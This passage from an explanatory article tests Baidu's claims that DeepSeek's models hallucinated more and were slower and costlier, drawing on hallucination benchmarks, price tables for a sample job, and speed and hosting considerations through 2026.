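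The press release's claim that reasoning models hallucinate less doesn't hold for every model in the table either. It holds for Baidu's pair, and by two or three points for Claude 4 Opus and Qwen 3. But R1 scored 5 points below V3, and the reasoning version of Grok 3 scored 7 below the ordinary one. Yao and colleagues' answer, that the effect depends on training, fits these results better.

### Later versions

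On 28 May 2025, less than five weeks after the speech, DeepSeek released an updated R1. Its release note lists reduced hallucinations among the changes, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI models and chips. DeepSeek's description of the model also mentions a lower hallucination rate but gives no figure. In a post on the Chinese app WeChat, DeepSeek said that hallucinations had fallen by about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarising, the Bahraini news site GDN Online reported.

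On Vectara's leaderboard, the updated R1 had a hallucination rate of 7.7%, down from 14.3%, a fall of 46%. The rate fell even though R1's summaries grew from an average of 77 words to 139, which left more room for error. R1 was still a long way behind the best models. DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, had a rate of 5.5%.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced its test with a harder one, using more than 7,700 articles, some of them very long, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The rate is still the percentage of summaries that HHEM flags, counting only the articles a model agrees to summarise, but the articles and instructions are different, so the new figures can't be compared with the old ones. Vectara reported that R1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all hallucinated in more than 10% of their summaries on the new test, and Google's new Gemini 3 Pro in 13.6%. The problem had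 seemed peculiar to R1 in January, but by then it was common among the strongest reasoning models. DeepSeek's newer model, V3.2, was close to the leader, a small Google model at 3.3%.

There appears to be no independent hallucination test that covers both DeepSeek V4 and ERNIE 5, the current generations. Readers who look for one will probably find AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 27 wrong and declines 3 therefore has a hallucination rate of 27 out of 30, or 90%. A model that gets 30 right and 35 wrong and declines 35 has a rate of only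 50%, although it gave more wrong answers. The rate describes how a model behaves on questions it fails to answer correctly, so it can't be compared with Vectara's percentages of summaries.

One published comparison does favour Baidu's newer model. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists ERNIE 5.0 at 74.0% correct in February 2026 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode at 28.0%. The page doesn't list who ran the test, and V3.2 is the generation before V4. Still, ERNIE 5.0 answered at most 26% of the questions falsely, and DeepSeek's score is almost the same as the one Yao and colleagues recorded for R1 a year earlier. If the figures are right, Baidu has moved far ahead in factual recall, where ERNIE 4.5 Turbo had been weakest. However, SimpleQA doesn't give models a text to follow, so the result is little evidence of whether ERNIE 5.0 would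 stick to a merchant's list of offers.

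## The claim that DeepSeek was slow and expensive

Li's larger complaint was that most other large models on the Chinese market were faster and cheaper to call than the full-size DeepSeek.

Li was right that DeepSeek's models were more expensive than the two he was launching, going by DeepSeek's daytime list prices. But they cost much less at night, and Baidu itself had sold them at a deep discount. His criticism of their speed was reasonable for R1 and for DeepSeek's overloaded service, but the case that V3 was a slow model is much weaker.

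### DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap

The complaint about price surprised people because DeepSeek was famous for low prices. When it released V3, DeepSeek (2024) priced it at $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, and called it the "best value in the market". The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had similar benchmark scores, cost $3 per million input tokens, about 11 times as much. R1 cost twice as much as V3, at $0.55 and $2.19 according to DeepSeek (2025), but was still cheap for a reasoning model.

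Li was comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese models, though, and DeepSeek had recently raised its prices. For its first 45 days, V3 had a promotional price of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. TechNode's *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025) reported that the input price doubled and the output price quadrupled on 9 February 2025. Some of V3's reputation for being cheap therefore came from a promotion that had ended before Li spoke.

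### Baidu's price comparison

Baidu charged 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 3.2 yuan per million output tokens for ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, and 1 yuan and 4 yuan for X1 Turbo. It advertised these prices as 40% of V3's and 25% of R1's, respectively, which implies list prices of 2 and 8 yuan for V3 and 4 and 16 yuan for R1. DeepSeek's price page listed those prices, as did the April 2025 price list of ctyun, China Telecom's cloud service, which also sold access to V3 and R1.

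The table shows what a job with 2 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would have cost, in yuan, at several rates from early 2025. A company might use roughly that many to summarise a large batch of customer complaints.

| Model and seller | Input, per million | Output, per million | Whole job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| V3 from DeepSeek, daytime | 2 | 8 | 12 |
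| V3 from DeepSeek, night | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| V3 from Baidu, February offer | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| ERNIE X1 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| R1 from DeepSeek, daytime | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| R1 from DeepSeek, night | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| R1 from Baidu, February offer | 2 | 8 | 12 |

Baidu's ratios were accurate for the daytime, but its price advantage over V3 was new. Chang and Chen reported that Baidu had cut the price of its general model by 80%, so ERNIE 4.5, launched in March, must have cost 4 and 16 yuan. The same job would have cost 24 yuan on that model, twice as much as on V3. Baidu's reasoning model, X1, had always been cheaper than DeepSeek's R1, costing half as much before X1's 50% price cut and a quarter as much after it.

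Li said during the keynote that high prices were "a big obstacle for developers", according to Neowin's *Baidu launches ERNIE X1 Turbo and ERNIE 4.5 Turbo models* (2025). Until that day, Baidu's general model cost developers more than DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek also discounted repeated input, such as long instructions that a shop's software sends with every question. It stored its work on such text and charged 0.5 yuan per million tokens to reuse it with V3. This could have cut the price of the V3 job from 12 yuan to as little as 9, still well above ERNIE 4.5 Turbo's listed price.

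### Cheaper ways to buy DeepSeek

The night discount made a bigger difference. From 26 February 2025, DeepSeek took 75% off R1 and 50% off V3 between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025). The discount was still in force when Li spoke, since DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025) gives its end date as 4 September. During those hours, R1 cost the same as X1 Turbo, and V3 cost 25% more than ERNIE 4.5 Turbo.

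A company could summarise documents overnight to get the off-peak discount, but a merchant couldn't move a live broadcast to four in the morning. The discount was also more useful abroad. Reuters' *China's Deepseek cuts off-peak pricing by up to 75%* gave the hours as 16:30 to 00:30 GMT, which covers most of the afternoon in New York.

Customers didn't have to buy from DeepSeek, because its models had open weights. By early February, the cloud services of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei had all made V3 and R1 available, as Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek* reported.

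Baidu's offer was especially cheap. The Standard's *Qianfan Technology brings DeepSeek AI models to Hong Kong market* listed its "ultra-low-price" rates as 2 and 8 yuan for R1, and 0.8 and 1.6 yuan for V3. Baidu Geek Talk's engineering post *How Baidu Cloud Slashes Inference Costs* put Baidu's DeepSeek prices at 30–50% of the official rates and mentioned a free period.

At those rates, V3 from Baidu cost a third less for the job in the table than ERNIE 4.5 Turbo did in April, when Baidu presented that model as the cheap alternative. The V3 price was a launch offer made less than three months before the speech, and it may have ended by then. Even with the offer, R1 cost twice as much as X1 Turbo.

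Few other sellers seem to have gone that low. ctyun charged DeepSeek's full list price, although it gave new customers 25 million free tokens per model to use within two weeks. Alibaba Cloud's *deepseek r1 by siliconflow* still lists a version of R1, supplied by the hosting company SiliconFlow, at 4 and 16 yuan. ctyun charged far less for small models trained on R1's output. One with 32 billion parameters cost 1.3 yuan per million tokens of input or output, so the whole job would have cost 3.9 yuan. Li's complaint was about the full model, but many customers who found that too expensive could have used a small one, with some loss of quality.

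Baidu's price ratios also cover only its own models. Li's claim was about most of the Chinese market, and he couldn't establish it by pricing two Baidu products below a competitor's.

### Price per token and cost per task

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently, so the same document may use more tokens on one model than on another, as ctyun warned its customers. The larger reason is that some models write much longer answers than others. This matters most for reasoning models, because the customer pays for the chain of reasoning as well as the final answer.

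According to SemiAnalysis, R1 generated an average of about 12,000 reasoning tokens per question on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At 16 yuan per million tokens, each question cost about 0.19 yuan. A direct 1,000-token answer from V3 would cost 0.008 yuan, about one twenty-fourth as much, though R1's price per token was only double V3's.

The updated R1 of May 2025 used about 23,000 tokens per question. The price per token hadn't changed, so the cost per question nearly doubled, to 0.37 yuan. R1 also got 87.5% of the questions right, up from 70%. A customer who needed correct answers might have been happy to pay more, but a price list wouldn't have shown the increase in cost per question.

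The same arithmetic applies to Baidu's comparison. X1 Turbo cost 25% as much per token as R1, so it would have lost its price advantage if it needed four times as many tokens to do the same work. A gap that large is unlikely between two reasoning models, but a smaller one could easily have raised X1 Turbo's cost for the same work to 40% or 50% of R1's.

The software around a model can affect its cost just as much. Princeton HAL's *DeepSeek R1 (January 2025)* lists results for R1 running inside different agent programs, all at $3 per million input tokens and $7 per million output tokens, several times DeepSeek's own price. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research, R1 cost $24.95 with one program and $81.11 with another. It succeeded on only 4.45% of the tasks with the cheaper program and 6.67% with the more expensive one.

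### What "slow" can mean

Engineers usually measure the speed of a language model in two ways. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. Output speed is the number of tokens the model generates per second after that. A long prompt or a queue mainly affects time to first token.

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, so neither number directly measures how long users wait for the answer. Suppose a model takes one second to start and then produces 60 tokens a second, the speed DeepSeek advertised for V3. It finishes a direct reply of 120 tokens in three seconds. If it first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the reply begins after 51 seconds. At R1's average of 12,000 tokens for an AIME question, the reasoning alone takes 200 seconds, and at the updated version's 23,000 it takes more than six minutes.

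In a live shopping broadcast, even 51 seconds is far too long, so Li's complaint was fair if he meant R1. But the delay comes from reasoning before answering, which X1 Turbo also does. V3 doesn't have this delay. People speak at perhaps three or four tokens a second, so a digital host using V3 at close to its advertised speed would have its next sentence ready long before it finished the current one.

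An open model's speed also depends on the host's chips and on how many customers share them. Processing many requests together uses the chips more efficiently and lowers the cost of each token, but each customer gets tokens more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* puts the cost on Nvidia's H100 chips at $15.63 per million tokens when each user gets 99 tokens a second, and $4.18 when each gets 68. Processing about 640 requests at once lowers the cost to $1.32, but each user waits longer. Nvidia's newer B300 chips can give each user 68 tokens a second for $0.54 per million tokens.

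These figures are from 2026, and American export controls limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips. The figures still show that a host can usually make the same R1 model faster by spending more, or cheaper by running it more slowly. A customer who finds R1 both slow and expensive may have good reason to complain about the host.

### An overloaded service

DeepSeek's own service was under heavy strain in early 2025. When it reopened sales of API credit on 25 February, it warned that capacity would be short during the day, Bloomberg reported. The night discount, which began the next day, was meant to move some demand to quieter hours.

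Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How to Access DeepSeek Models for Free via Alibaba Cloud Baileian*, a guide to Alibaba's cloud platform, described delays and failures to respond at DeepSeek and recommended Alibaba's copy of the models. Alibaba was obviously trying to win customers, but it wasn't alone in reporting the problem. At the end of April, within days of Li's speech, a reseller still warned in its price list on Apifox, a software documentation site, that heavy demand could slow responses from V3 and R1, and told customers to test them first.

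Developers who called DeepSeek directly had good reason to describe it as slow. But the delays came from a shortage of machines, and customers could avoid them by using another host. Baidu was one of those hosts, and its engineers had been proud of how well they ran the models.

In their February post, they described splitting the work into two stages on separate machines. The first stage, prefill, processes the customer's prompt and so largely determines the time to first token. The second, decode, writes the reply one token at a time and determines the output speed. When both stages share machines, one customer's long prompt can delay other customers' replies. Baidu also reused stored results for repeated text and sent requests to machines that already held those results. They reported that the system met its targets for both measures of speed while serving more requests at lower cost.

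That is hard to reconcile with what Li said less than three months later. Perhaps Baidu's targets were modest, or demand had outgrown its machines too. Li may also have been thinking mainly of R1's long reasoning. Baidu advertised the Turbo models as faster than its own earlier ones, which doesn't show they were faster than V3.

### Prices after the speech

DeepSeek's prices have gone up and down several times since April 2025. In August it replaced V3 and R1 with a single model, V3.1, which could answer with or without reasoning. In September it changed its prices and ended the night discount. Baidu hosted V3.1 at 4 yuan for input and 12 for output, according to its *DeepSeek-V3.1上线公告*, so the job in the table would have cost 20 yuan. That was slightly less than R1's daytime price for the job and more than three times its night price.

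That autumn DeepSeek (2025) announced price cuts of more than 50%, and by March 2026 its V3.2 model cost $0.28 and $0.42, according to *DeepSeek V3.2 (non-thinking)* (2026) on the price tracker LLM API 公開価格.

In May 2026, a month after releasing V4, DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent, setting the price at 3 yuan for input and 6 for output. Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that Amazon, Microsoft and some Chinese cloud companies were instead raising prices. Analysts attributed the cut to a more efficient design, which needed 27% of its predecessor's computing power on very long texts, and to DeepSeek's work on running its models on Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

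Baidu hadn't changed its Turbo prices in yuan, judging by the dollar figures in LLM Reference's *Baidu Qianfan Models*, but its newer models were much more expensive. The next table gives the cost of the same job in dollars at Baidu's prices from about May 2026.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Whole job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | $0.12 | $0.47 | $0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, May | $0.44 | $0.87 | $1.75 |
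| DeepSeek V4-Pro, August, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $3.30 |
| ERNIE 5.1 | $0.59 | $2.65 | $3.83 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | $0.89 | $3.54 | $5.32 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, August, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 | $6.60 |

In May 2026, the same job cost a third as much on DeepSeek's flagship as on ERNIE 5.0, and less than half as much as on ERNIE 5.1. If Li had repeated his complaint about price that month, it would have been wrong as a comparison between the two companies' best models.

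The claim about price became more plausible in August, when DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's peak output price to more than four times the old rate. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) quoted the company as saying it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". DeepSeek (2026) advertised off-peak rates as 50% lower than peak rates, but even off-peak, the job in the table cost nearly twice as much as it had in May. DeepSeek was still much cheaper than American companies. V4-Pro's peak output price was $3.96 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

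The peak hours were 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* limited them to weekdays. An evening shopping broadcast would have qualified for the lower rate, but a call centre would have paid the full price for most of its working day. DeepSeek was using price to move demand away from busy hours, as it had in early 2025.

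On 10 September DeepSeek cut prices again with V4.1-Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gave the off-peak price as 1 yuan for input and 4 for output, with double rates at peak times. The off-peak price is the same as Baidu's price for X1 Turbo at the Wuhan conference, and the peak price is the same as DeepSeek's price for V3 that day.

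Other companies still set their own prices for DeepSeek's models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing hosts, the April version of V4-Pro changed price six times between 10 and 28 November 2026, with input prices ranging from $0.53 to $1.28 per million tokens, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek Announces V4 Flash Vision Exp, First Experimental Multimodal Model* (2026).

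Baidu is still one of the hosts. According to the tracker modelcompare.dev (2026), Baidu sold V4.1-Flash in mid-November at $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, about the same as DeepSeek's peak rate. The open 300-billion-parameter version of Baidu's own ERNIE 4.5 cost $0.28 and $1.10.
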